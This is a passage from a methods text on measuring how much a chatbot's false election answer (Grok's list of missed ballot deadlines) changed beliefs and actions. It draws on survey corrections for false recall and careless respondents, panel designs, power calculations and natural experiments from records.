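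These buyers only said what they would do, and the volunteers in the conspiracy experiments only wrote mock posts. The posts suggest that belief and behaviour can diverge. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed what people were willing to share far more than arguments for it did, although both kinds of argument changed private belief by similar amounts.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured real actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI that argued for a petition raised the share who signed it, with their real names and email addresses, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was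 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a true correlation of 0.5 would also fit the data, so the two effects may be related. The result is still a reason not to infer actions directly from changes in belief.

The AI got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, but it changed attitudes mainly among those who didn't. This suggests measuring both what convinced partisans did after seeing Grok's list and what undecided people believed. Seeing the list might have led a Trump supporter to post it even if he already thought the Democrats had run out of time.

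## Asking people afterwards in surveys and panels

Experiments measure how a false answer affects volunteers who read it for a study. Surveys can ask people who were around when a chatbot's false answer was circulating whether they remember the claim, believe it or acted on it, but their responses to all three questions are less reliable than they look.

People forget most of what they scroll past. They also "remember" claims they never saw, because a plausible claim seems like something they must have seen. Someone who holds the false belief may have got it elsewhere or may be guessing. A survey done weeks later has to ask what people believed at the time, and those who have since learned the truth may think they always knew it. Reports of actions are the least reliable, because few people act on any one claim and a few careless answers can outnumber the true reports.

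### Headlines that nobody had published

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, dealt with false memories by asking about stories they had made up, an idea they borrowed from surveys on conspiracy theories. Three weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, they surveyed 1,208 adults from an online panel about 30 headlines. Fourteen were false stories that had circulated, such as the claim that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, and ten were true. The other six were placebo items, made from three invented stories, each with one version damaging to Hillary Clinton and one damaging to Trump. One of the invented stories was about foundation staff who diverted money to buy alcohol for parties in the Caribbean.

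The invented stories had to be as believable as the false ones that had actually circulated. Allcott and Gentzkow tested several in a pilot survey, kept three that people found about as plausible as the lesser-known false stories, and searched Google to make sure nobody had published them. They then showed each respondent seven of the circulated false headlines, three invented ones and five true ones. For each headline they asked, "Do you recall seeing this reported or discussed prior to the election?" They also asked whether the respondent's best guess at the time would have been that it was true.

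On average, 15.3% of respondents recalled a false headline that had circulated, and 14.1% recalled an invented one. The difference of 1.2 percentage points estimates the share who had really seen a false headline and remembered it, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 2.9 points. Subtracting the recall of invented headlines follows the same logic as Lanyado's dummy package.

Allcott and Gentzkow used the difference to estimate how many false stories the average American adult saw and remembered. The average false headline in the survey had 386,000 shares on Facebook, and all the false stories in their database together had 38 million. If remembered exposure rises in proportion to shares, the estimate is 1.14 stories per adult. The uncorrected 15.3% would have given about 15. But the interval around the difference carries over, so the corrected figure could be anything from zero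 to about 2.8.

Their *Online Appendix* (2017) states the two assumptions behind the subtraction: that nobody forgets a story they saw, and that the invented stories are exactly as plausible as the others. The first is certainly false, as they acknowledge, though they ran the survey soon after the election to limit forgetting. The second is hard to check. The share of people who said they had both seen and believed a headline was 7.9% for the circulated falsehoods and 8.3% for the invented ones. Subtracting gives −0.4 percentage points, but a true rate of exposure can't be negative. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the invented headlines were a little too convincing.

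### Correcting for forgetting and false reports

A more general formula allows for forgetting as well as false memories. Let *p* be the share of respondents who say yes, *s* the share of people with the real experience who say yes (the true-positive rate), and *f* the share of everyone else who say yes (the false-positive rate). If π is the true share with the experience, then

p = π × s + (1 − π) × f

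and therefore

π = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With Allcott and Gentzkow's figures, *p* is 15.3% and *f* is 14.1%. If nobody forgot, *s* is 100% and the estimate of true exposure is 1.4%. This is slightly more than the 1.2% from simple subtraction, which takes off the false-memory rate for everyone, including people who saw the story. If only half of those who saw a headline would say so, *s* is 50% and the estimate rises to 3.3%.

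The correction makes little difference when the thing being measured is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of instruction files for AI agents, used an automatic check that flagged 26.1% of the files as vulnerable. The check caught 82.5% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. Correcting for these errors changed the share to 26.5%.

The correction can greatly change the estimate when something is rare. Suppose 0.5% of people cancelled a donation after hearing a false claim and all of them say so, while 2% of the others carelessly say yes. Among 10,000 respondents, 50 correctly report cancelling and 199 falsely report it. About 2.5% of the sample therefore reports cancelling, and four in five of those reports are false. With these rates, the formula recovers the true figure: (0.0249 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 0.005.

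But the investigator has to know *f* very precisely. If the survey finds the same 2.49%, the true share is 1% with a careless rate of 1.5%, but below 0.1% with a careless rate of 2.4%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a medical example in which 1.5% of people tested positive. Ignoring the test's errors, the 95% interval ran from 1.11% to 1.97%. One standard method of including them widened it to between 0.20% and 3.50%, because too little was known about how often healthy people test positive.

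### The people who said they drank bleach

In May 2020 a survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked 502 adults which cleaning practices they or someone in their household had used in the past month to prevent coronavirus. In *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020) reported that 4% had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, 4% soapy water and 4% other household cleaners. Four percent of American adults is about ten million people, but in this sample it was about 20. Gharpure and colleagues warned that the true rates might be higher, since people may not admit to risky behaviour.

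Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey that June and July with 600 and then 688 people, using the same questions and sample provider. They again got 4% for all three practices. They also added questions to catch careless respondents. In the first sample, 12% claimed to know what "wuttlet" means, which is not a word, another 12% said they could name from memory every senator who had ever served, and 6% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

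In the second sample, 55 people reported drinking or gargling a cleaning product, and 43 of them had failed a check. When asked whether they had meant to say yes, only three of the other 12 confirmed it. Two of those three said they had swallowed the product by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

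Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents made all the reports of drinking cleaners. That conclusion depends on the second sample. The first had no follow-up questions, and 1.3% of the respondents who passed every check still reported drinking cleaners. The study also doesn't rule out that some people drank bleach. The second sample had no credible case among 461 acceptable respondents, but by the rule of three the true share could still be as high as 0.65%, or about 1.7 million adults. The study does show that the 4% figure was worthless as evidence. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, a company that sells screening for online surveys, but readers can judge for themselves answers such as a reported weight of 1,900 pounds.

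Some respondents had misread the question. One reported gargling soapy water because their mother had once made them wash their mouth out for cursing. Misreading also makes it hard to choose an impossible event as a placebo item. If we use the 6% who reported a fatal heart attack as the false-positive rate for bleach, the formula gives a negative number of bleach drinkers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this always happens when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. People who had survived a heart attack probably overlooked the word "fatal", so the item produced more false reports than the bleach question. A placebo item should be about as easy to misread as the real one.

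Careless respondents also create false links between answers. In the CDC survey, 39% of people who reported a risky practice also reported a health problem from cleaning products, compared with 16% of the rest. Litman and colleagues found that such practices explained 27% of the variation in symptoms among problematic respondents in their first sample, but only 3.5% among the others. The same could happen in a survey about a chatbot's claim. Suppose nobody in a sample of 1,000 acted on the claim, but 60 people saw it and another 40, who didn't, say yes to every question. One hundred people would then report seeing the claim, and 40% of them would report acting on it, compared with none of the rest, which would make the claim look very harmful.

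### How many respondents say yes to anything

The false-positive rate of 2% in the donation example was optimistic for an opt-in survey, in which people sign themselves up and earn small rewards. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Eight percent said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. At least one of the four claims came from 18% of respondents. If 0.5% of people really took an action and the false-positive rate were 8%, 8.5% would report taking it, and 94% of those reports would be false.

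Random samples have far fewer of these respondents. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that the figure was 3% when Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. This is a strong reason to pay for a random sample when the belief or action is rare.

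Screening an opt-in sample helps too. When Mercer removed everyone who had claimed one of the four impossible things, the share answering yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%. Matching people to voter records raised that share to 12%, mainly because honest respondents were less willing to give their names and addresses. Some careless people remain after any screening. The items used to remove the others can't measure how many are left, so the survey needs another impossible item to use in the formula.

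Some respondents may also be software. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes research showing that language models can rig online polls. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks people's devices and past answers. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it. Mercer classed only 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, but that counts only the ones that were easy to spot, and the answers date from 2024. Impossible items, such as asking whether someone has been to the Space Station, are unlikely to catch a good language model, because it would answer no.

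### A question set for Grok's list

The survey below could have gone out on 5 August 2024, two weeks after Grok's false answer appeared.

| Question | Answers offered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| As far as you know, can the Democrats still put a new presidential candidate on the ballot in your state? | Yes, no, don't know | Belief |
| Before today, did you see or hear that the deadline for naming candidates had passed in these states? | Yes, no or not sure for Minnesota, New Mexico, Indiana, Colorado, Missouri and Virginia | Recall; the last three were not on Grok's list |
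| Where did you see or hear it? | Grok, a picture of a chatbot's answer, a politician, a news report, a friend, a chatbot with an invented name | Source |
| Since 21 July, have you done any of these things? | Cancelled a political donation, called an election office, told someone that a deadline had passed, given evidence to the Federal Ballot Deadline Board | Action; the board does not exist |
| You said that you did this. What exactly did you do, and when? | Open text, after each reported action | Checking |

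The belief question comes first because the second question would reveal the claim. The survey should end by giving respondents the real deadlines, or it will spread the rumour further.

Colorado, Missouri and Virginia are the placebo items. Georgia, Nevada and Wisconsin would be poor choices because other versions of the rumour named them, and the investigator should check that no version named Colorado, Missouri or Virginia. The survey should leave out the respondent's own state, since people pay more attention to news about where they live. Someone who had heard only a general rumour that the Democrats were too late might say yes to all six states. The difference in yes answers between Grok's three states and the three placebos would therefore isolate exposure to Grok's list or a copy of it.

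Suppose that 9% say yes to the average listed state and 7% to the average unlisted one, and that half of those who saw the list would say so. True exposure is then (9 − 7) ÷ (50 − 7), or 4.7%. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the two-point difference is roughly one point. Dividing that by the same 43 points gives a margin of about 2% of adults, or six million people. The survey could therefore have shown whether tens of millions had seen the list, but it was too imprecise to distinguish the earlier middle estimate of 430,000 readers from two million.

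### Asking the same people before and after

A panel questions the same people repeatedly. If one wave of questions happens to come before the falsehood and another after it, each person's later belief can be compared with their own earlier one. The effect is the change among exposed people minus the change among everyone else:

E = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is the share of exposed people who hold the false belief, B is the share of unexposed people who hold it, and 1 and 2 refer to the first and second survey waves. If belief rises from 10% to 20% among the exposed and from 8% to 12% among the unexposed, the effect is 6 points, whereas a single survey afterwards would have given an estimate of 8 points.

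Whether the first wave asks about the right falsehood is largely luck, because nobody knows which one is coming. Rumours about missed deadlines in Nevada and Wisconsin were already circulating in early July 2024, so a pollster might have thought to ask about deadlines that month. More often the first wave contains only general questions, such as party, news habits and trust in chatbots, which still help to match exposed people with similar unexposed ones. Asking about the deadline in the first wave can also change the result by prompting people to look up the answer, so it's sensible to ask only a random half of the panel.

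Exposed people differ from the rest because they partly choose what they see. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, found that even most Trump supporters encountered little material of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Those who do encounter such claims are likely to follow politics unusually closely. Subtracting the first wave removes lasting differences, such as distrust of Democrats, but not differences in what else people saw between the waves. Someone who read enough political posts to find Grok's list probably also heard Mike Johnson call a switch "unlawful", and the 6 points would include his influence. A better comparison group would be people who read just as much about politics that week but missed the list.

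### Linking answers to browsing and chat records

Self-reported media use is prone to error, as Weeks and colleagues note, so researchers have linked panels to records of what people opened. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025) combined two survey waves of 1,194 Americans around the 2020 election with 21 million browsing records. *The electoral misinformation nexus* (Mont Alverne and colleagues, 2024) used four waves and 42 million clicks from 2,200 people. These studies relate beliefs to the kinds of sites and media people use, but someone can visit an untrustworthy site every day without encountering a particular claim.

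*Exposure to campaign claims in mobile browsing and survey data* (2020) comes closer to what the Grok case needs. It linked a full log of people's phone activity to their beliefs about eight fact-checked claims from the 2017 British election, measured in two survey waves. The effect of exposure varied from claim to claim, so an estimate for one falsehood may not hold for another. For three of the claims, beliefs shifted when the exposure came from sources that fitted the political story around the claim, whether or not those sources had the claim right.

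Chat records would be better still for measuring first-hand exposure, because they also identify people who received the false answer but have forgotten it. The share of recorded recipients who still say they saw the claim is the true-positive rate *s*, which survey researchers otherwise have to guess. Even a few hundred respondents with linked chat records would give a usable estimate of *s*, provided that people who agree to share their records don't have unusually good memories.

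### How large a panel has to be

Even a large panel contains few people who saw any one claim. If 1% of people were exposed, a panel of 2,000 has about 20 of them. If four of those 20 believe the claim, the true share among everyone exposed could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 40%.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in belief at the usual 5% significance level, the number of exposed people needed is roughly

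n = 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₀(1 − P₀)/99] ÷ (P₁ − P₀)²

P₁ and P₀ are the shares of exposed and unexposed people who believe the claim. The formula includes 99 because the panel has 99 unexposed people for each exposed one. The table applies the formula to three assumed effects.

| Unexposed who believe it | Exposed who believe it | Exposed people needed | Panel needed if 1% were exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
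| 8% | 30% | 34 | 3,400 |
| 8% | 18% | 116 | 11,600 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,114 | 111,400 |

Surveying the panel before the falsehood appears lowers these numbers because people's earlier answers explain some of the variation between them. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is ρ, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required number by about 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.6 would cut the largest panel to about 71,000 people, still far more than most research budgets allow. The 1% figure is also high for Grok's list, since the middle estimate of 430,000 readers is less than 0.2% of American adults. At that share, even a 10-point effect would take a panel of about 70,000 without the earlier survey.

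Relying on people's own reports of exposure makes matters worse. If 1% saw the claim and 2% of the others wrongly say they did, two thirds of the "exposed" group never saw it. If those people believe the claim no more often than others who never saw it, a true effect of 10 points shrinks to about 3.4, and the panel has to be about twice as large to detect it. If they tend to say yes to any survey question, the apparent effect could instead be far too big.

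The cheapest solution is to start with the people who were exposed. A chatbot company could search its logs for users who received the false answer and invite 1,000 of them to a survey, along with 1,000 similar users who didn't. Those 2,000 people would reveal more about first-hand exposure than a general panel of 50,000.

### Asking whether the chatbot influenced them

Asking people whether a chatbot changed their minds is an unreliable way to measure its influence. The British election survey asked chatbot users whether the chatbot had influenced their decision to vote, and most said no. To answer correctly, they would have to know what they would have done without it, which they couldn't observe. They may also not remember what they thought beforehand. Some people dislike admitting that a machine persuaded them, and others credit it for an opinion they already held.

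Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 30 out of 100 users, and 12 of the 30 realise it. Ten of the other 70 wrongly think it influenced them, so 22% of users say it influenced them. In a second group of 100, the chatbot changes nobody's mind, but 22 people say it did, so the survey result is the same.

The correction formula can't be used for the question about influence, because nobody's true answer is known. Pew knows that nobody uses Fizzypress, so it can count every yes as an error. There is no such check for influence, because the true answer depends on what each person would have believed or done without the chatbot's claim. Wu and colleagues asked people how much an AI's response had influenced them, but they also had ratings from before and after the response, so they did not have to rely on the answers.

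A survey after the event has no such ratings, so it is better to ask people when they acted, which at least rules out anything they did before the chatbot answered.

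## Natural experiments in records of behaviour

Surveys depend on people's memory and honesty. Records that organisations keep for their own purposes, such as an election office's call log or a health agency's count of reported injuries, show what people did at the time. Researchers can use these records in a natural experiment when a false claim reached some people, places or dates but not comparable ones, for reasons unrelated to what those people would have done anyway. Because the researcher doesn't decide who sees the claim, the hard part is showing that nothing else explains the difference in behaviour.

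### A count interrupted at a known date

The simplest design needs one series of counts and a date. The researcher fits a trend to the counts from before the falsehood appeared, extends it past that date, and measures how far the real counts depart from it:

Yₜ = a + b × t + c × Aₜ + d × Aₜ × (t − T) + eₜ

Yₜ is the count in week t, and T is the week in which the falsehood appeared. Aₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The existing trend is a + b × t, c is the sudden jump, d is any change in the trend afterwards, and eₜ is chance variation. Suppose calls to an office rise by two a week, from 100 to 118 over ten weeks, and the office then gets 150 in week T. The trend predicted 120, so the estimated jump is 30. Comparing 150 with the earlier average of 109 would give an estimate of 41.

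The design assumes that the trend would have continued, that nothing else relevant happened at the same time, and that the office kept recording calls the same way.

Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, applied a version of this design to the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine could cause autism. Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested the link in a paper published in *The Lancet* in February 1998, which the journal retracted in 2010. Pollsters had asked Americans almost nothing about MMR's safety before 1998, so Motta and Stecula counted reports of suspected MMR injuries in a US government database from 1990 to 2019. They estimated that the paper led to an immediate increase of about 70 reports a month (95% interval 52 to 89). Reports had typically numbered fewer than 2,000 a year, so this was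 a rise of at least 40%.

In one place the article gives the increase as 70 a week, which must be a mistake. An increase that large would have immediately added more than 3,600 reports a year, but the yearly total did not pass 4,000 until 2004.

Reports about MMR might have risen because parents had become more suspicious of all vaccines, or because doctors found reporting easier. To test this, Motta and Stecula repeated the analysis with the vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection. Wakefield's paper had made no claims about that vaccine, but reports about it also rose slightly after the paper. The rise was not statistically significant once they allowed for a curved trend, but they had used straight lines for MMR, so the test does less to rule out the other explanations than it seems to. They also averaged six estimates based on the same reports, which probably makes the interval too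 narrow.

The main difficulty is that the reports are an imperfect measure of what parents believed. Doctors and other vaccine providers file them in consultation with parents, so some of the increase may come from doctors who had read about autism and were watching for it. The reports also miss parents who believed Wakefield and refused the vaccine, because they had no injury to report. The study is good evidence that the paper changed behaviour in the United States, but we can't tell from 70 reports a month how many people believed its claim.

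### Comparing two changes

A second series that the falsehood didn't affect can show what would have happened anyway. This is the difference-in-differences comparison that the panel surveys used, with places or groups of pages instead of respondents. For counts that grow or shrink in proportion, it is easier to divide than to subtract:

R = (A₂ ÷ A₁) ÷ (B₂ ÷ B₁)

A is the exposed series, B is the comparison series, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after. If R is 1.10, the exposed series grew 10% more than the comparison series predicts.

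*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows how much a platform's growth can inflate an apparent effect. It studied web pages reworked to draw more visitors from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's referrals grew 38-fold from the lowest day to the highest. On monthly totals, referrals to the reworked pages grew 6.1-fold between January and May 2026, but those to untouched pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. The estimated effect of the reworking is therefore a factor of 1.75.

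Even 1.75 depends on the assumption that the two kinds of page would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which they hadn't done before. In July 2025 the reworked pages had slightly fewer visits than the untouched ones, but by January 2026, when the calculation begins, they already had 4.67 times as many. Some of their later growth may have been a continuation of that trend.

*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) combined a comparison group with trends. In late 2020 and early 2021, Facebook began removing false claims about vaccines and the accounts that repeated them. The researchers followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups about vaccines, some hostile to them and some favourable. They used data from the year before 15 November 2020 to project each series forward, then compared the projections with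 what happened up to February 2022.

| | Antivaccine, relative to trend | Provaccine, relative to trend | Antivaccine change ÷ provaccine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.37) |
| Engagement on pages | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.94 (0.36 to 2.45) |
| Engagement in groups | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.22 (0.94 to 1.56) |

Antivaccine posts became much rarer, but Broniatowski and colleagues found no fall in total engagement with them (likes, comments, shares and other reactions). For pages, the interval is so wide that engagement could have fallen by nearly two thirds or more than doubled relative to provaccine pages. The result for groups is more informative because its interval excludes a relative fall of more than about 6%.

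The comparison series is a weak point. The policy affected it too, since Facebook removed 12 of the 102 provaccine pages and 3 of the 8 provaccine groups. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within weeks of the policy's start, and there is little reason to think that supporters and opponents would have reacted to them in equal proportion. Some activity may also have moved to private groups or other channels. Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech made this point in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*, saying that measuring how much moved would require the platform's own data.

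The study gives a reason not to treat removed posts as prevented exposures when estimating harm. It has no data on what anyone believed.

### An outside factor that shifts exposure

Even the best comparison group may differ from the exposed group in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can sometimes get round this with an instrument, a factor that changes how many people see the message but affects the outcome in no other way. They measure how much the instrument changes exposure and how much it changes the outcome, then divide:

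effect of exposure = (Y₁ − Y₀) ÷ (D₁ − D₀)

Y is the outcome, D is the share of people exposed, and 1 and 0 stand for places with and without the instrument. Suppose a cable company happens to give a channel a convenient number in some towns. In those towns, 12% of people watch the channel and 3.2% skip a vaccination, compared with 8% and 3.0% elsewhere. The convenient number raised viewing by 4 percentage points and skipped vaccinations by 0.2 points, so watching the channel made 5% of the extra viewers skip a vaccination.

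Dividing by a small number magnifies mistakes. If the towns with the convenient number also had slightly worse clinics, and this explained 0.1 of the 0.2 points, the true effect would be 2.5%, half the estimate. The assumption that the instrument works only through exposure is called the exclusion restriction. No statistical test can prove it, so researchers must argue for it case by case.

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, used an instrumental variable to study two Fox News hosts at the start of the pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from January 2020, while Sean Hannity largely ignored it or played it down through February and early March. Their programmes ran back to back and had been very similar until then. In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or older, Hannity's viewers said they had begun taking precautions four to five days later than viewers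 of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. But people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity.

The instrument was Z = s × f, where s is the share of households with the television on during Hannity's hour, leaving out those watching Fox, and f is Fox's share of the local audience outside the two hosts' hours. More people end up watching Hannity in places where people like to watch television at that hour and Fox is popular. The researchers also controlled for viewing habits and Fox's popularity separately, so the estimate relies only on the combination of the two.

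The researchers found that a one standard deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's led to 26% more Covid-19 deaths by 28 March, 38% more by 4 April and 33% more by 11 April, although the last figure is less certain. The timing supports their explanation. The gap between the programmes was widest in mid-February, and gaps followed in viewers' precautions about two weeks later, then in cases, and finally in deaths. A permanent difference between counties that favoured Hannity and those that favoured Carlson would not produce that sequence.

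The size of the effect is much less certain. Without the instrument, the estimate for 28 March was 4%, less than a sixth as large. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that errors in the audience figures lowered the estimate without it, and that the instrument gives more weight to older counties, where more people die. The exclusion restriction could also fail. They acknowledge that the instrument could change how much people watch other Fox programmes, and they tried a method that allows for this. They also analysed the logarithm of deaths plus one, which is hard to interpret as a percentage change in counties with hardly any deaths. Two other teams studied Fox News as a whole, and only one found a significant effect on deaths.

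The estimate also compares watching Hannity with watching Carlson. Compared with watching a film, Hannity's effect might have been smaller, because part of the estimated difference may come from lives that Carlson's warnings saved.

### The study that Grok's error would have allowed

Grok's false list, which named nine states, first appeared on 21 July 2024, and Grok itself stopped giving it on 31 July. The clear dates and the unnamed states available for comparison would make this an excellent natural experiment, but Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July, so the list's effects are hard to separate from those of his withdrawal.

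Several kinds of record could show an effect.

| Record | What the list might have changed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and emails to election offices | More questions about candidates' deadlines | Few offices may have noted the subject, and many callers are doubters or reporters |
| Web searches by state | More searches for a state's ballot deadline | Google publishes an index, not counts, and searches may reflect curiosity |
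| Political donations by date and state | Fewer donations from discouraged Democrats, or more from alarmed ones | Opposite reactions can cancel out |
| Voter registrations by day | Fewer, if readers thought their own deadline had passed | Campaigns were registering voters at the same time |

Comparing any of these records before and after the false claim would measure the effect of Biden's withdrawal. The nonprofit Vote.org registered 38,500 people in the 48 hours after his announcement, a 700% rise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden withdrawal spurs more than 38,000 voter registrations on Vote.org*. Democratic candidates received $179 million through the donation platform ActBlue in the first days of Harris's campaign, according to RNA News' *Harris bid energizes young voters as registrations surge*. The comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that telling people a deadline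 had passed made more of them register.

The weeks before are no better as a baseline. GBH's *Online voter registration spikes in Massachusetts following Biden dropout* (2024) quotes a Republican spokesman who credited the increase in registrations to his party's convention and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, both in the preceding ten days.

Grok's list didn't include Massachusetts, so the state's surge shows what the unnamed states can contribute. Suppose registrations would have risen eightfold everywhere, from 100 to 800 a day, and the list put off 2% of people in the named states. Their registrations would rise from 100 to 784. A before-and-after comparison shows a huge increase, but dividing the two changes gives R = 0.98, the right answer. With daily records from many states, the equation is

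log Yₛₜ = aₛ + gₜ + β × Nₛ × Aₜ + eₛₜ

Yₛₜ is the count in state s on day t. aₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, such as population, and gₜ accounts for nationwide events on each day, including Biden's withdrawal. Nₛ is 1 for the named states, and Aₜ is 1 from 21 July. For small effects, β is close to the proportional change due to the list.

The named group should exclude Ohio, Alabama and Washington because they had real deadline problems that spring. The comparison group should exclude Georgia, Nevada and Wisconsin because they had already been named in other rumours. That leaves six states in the named group: Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Texas.

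Michigan and Pennsylvania were battleground states, where any change of candidate would cause more excitement than in Indiana. Of the other battlegrounds, only Arizona and North Carolina can still be used for comparison. Possible running mates for Harris also made local news in Minnesota (Tim Walz) and Pennsylvania (Josh Shapiro), but the same happened in Arizona (Mark Kelly) and North Carolina (Roy Cooper), so this problem partly cancels out.

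If offices had noted the subject of each call, the investigator could also subtract the change in calls about something unrelated, such as where to vote. Greater excitement about the election in a state should increase both kinds of calls, while Grok's list should affect only calls about deadlines.

Comparing named with unnamed states can't correct for everything. Jindal and Sherman recorded that officials in Alabama, Indiana, Michigan and New Mexico had issued statements about their deadlines by 22 July. A Michigan resident might have called the office after hearing the denial without seeing the claim, so β would measure the combined effect of the list and the official response. The comparison would also miss any effect that was the same everywhere, for example if the list discouraged Democratic donors equally in California and Pennsylvania.

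An instrument for exposure would help, but there is no obvious one. The number of X subscribers in a county predicts how many people saw Grok's answer, but it also predicts how many saw other rumours on X.

A useful check is to run the whole calculation on dates when nothing happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports doing this with 66 placebo dates for an estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Reddit posts. For one measure, the placebo estimates clustered around zero and the estimate for ChatGPT's real launch fell among them, so there was no sign of an effect. For another, all 66 were negative because the series was falling throughout relative to its comparison group, so any launch date would have seemed to cause a decline. An investigator of Grok's list could run the same check with dates in May and June. They could also test false lists by randomly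 picking six states that Grok didn't name, a thousand times, and counting how often the estimated effect is as large as the one for the real list.

### How many extra calls it would take

The minimum detectable effect should be worked out before anyone requests the records. Suppose an election office gets 500 calls a day, so it expects 5,000 in the ten days from 21 July. If people call independently of one another, the total typically varies by the square root of 5,000, about 71 calls. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times that variation:

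minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √5,000 ≈ 200 calls, or 4%

This is the best case, because it assumes that the office knows exactly how many calls to expect. The office normally has to estimate that number from an earlier period's total, which also varies, and a comparison with another state adds two more such totals. The number of real calls also varies more than it would by chance alone.

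| Situation | Typical error of the estimate | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number known, purely random calls | 71 | 200 calls (4%) |
| Expected number taken from the previous ten days | 100 | 280 calls (5.6%) |
| Change compared with the change at a similar office in another state | 141 | 400 calls (8%) |
| The same comparison, if each ten-day total really varies by 5% | 500 | 1,400 calls (28%) |

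Using six named states and six comparison states would reduce the last figure to about 570 calls per office, or 11%, if the states fluctuate independently. Adding more days of data from the same states would help less, because a local controversy can last for weeks.

A rough forecast shows that Grok's list would add too few calls to detect in the total. If 430,000 Americans read the list, as in the middle estimate used earlier, about 7,000 of them lived in Minnesota. Suppose the list gave 22% of them a false belief and one in 200 of those people called the election office. The office would get about eight extra calls, but a detectable increase would take several hundred.

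Calls about candidates' deadlines are a better measure because there are fewer of them. If an office normally gets five a day, the same comparison of six pairs of states could detect an increase of about 16 calls per office, assuming purely random variation. But Biden's withdrawal must have prompted many such questions everywhere. If it multiplied these calls by ten, the smallest detectable increase would rise to about 38 per office. An effect of eight calls would still be too small to detect, but the effect would be detectable if the audience had been five times as large.

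### What a null result would exclude

Suppose the investigator compares total calls in the six pairs of states and finds no difference. With the realistic variation above, the 95% interval would run from about 400 fewer calls per office to 400 more, so the study would rule out a much larger increase. If one in every 200 new believers calls, a state the size of Minnesota is unlikely to have more than 80,000 of them, which is under 2% of its adults. If only one in 5,000 calls, the limit is two million, nearly half of the state's adults.

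If believers call fairly often, a null result could be evidence that Grok did not deceive a large part of the population, but it could not distinguish a few thousand believers from none.

A report of "no significant effect" is incomplete. The investigator should also give the interval, the number of believers or actions its upper end represents, and the assumed call rate.

### Outages, bans and silent fixes

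Chatbot outages and government blocks happen on dates that have nothing to do with election news. Millions of people suddenly can't use the service, and researchers can look for a change in what they do.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%, calculated from the paper's standard errors. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a placebo test showed no effect.

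The study suggests that some people act on a chatbot's answers within minutes. It had no record of anyone's prompts or trades, so we can't tell how many of the missing trades would have followed from false answers. If some investors switched to another chatbot, the measured effect would be too small.

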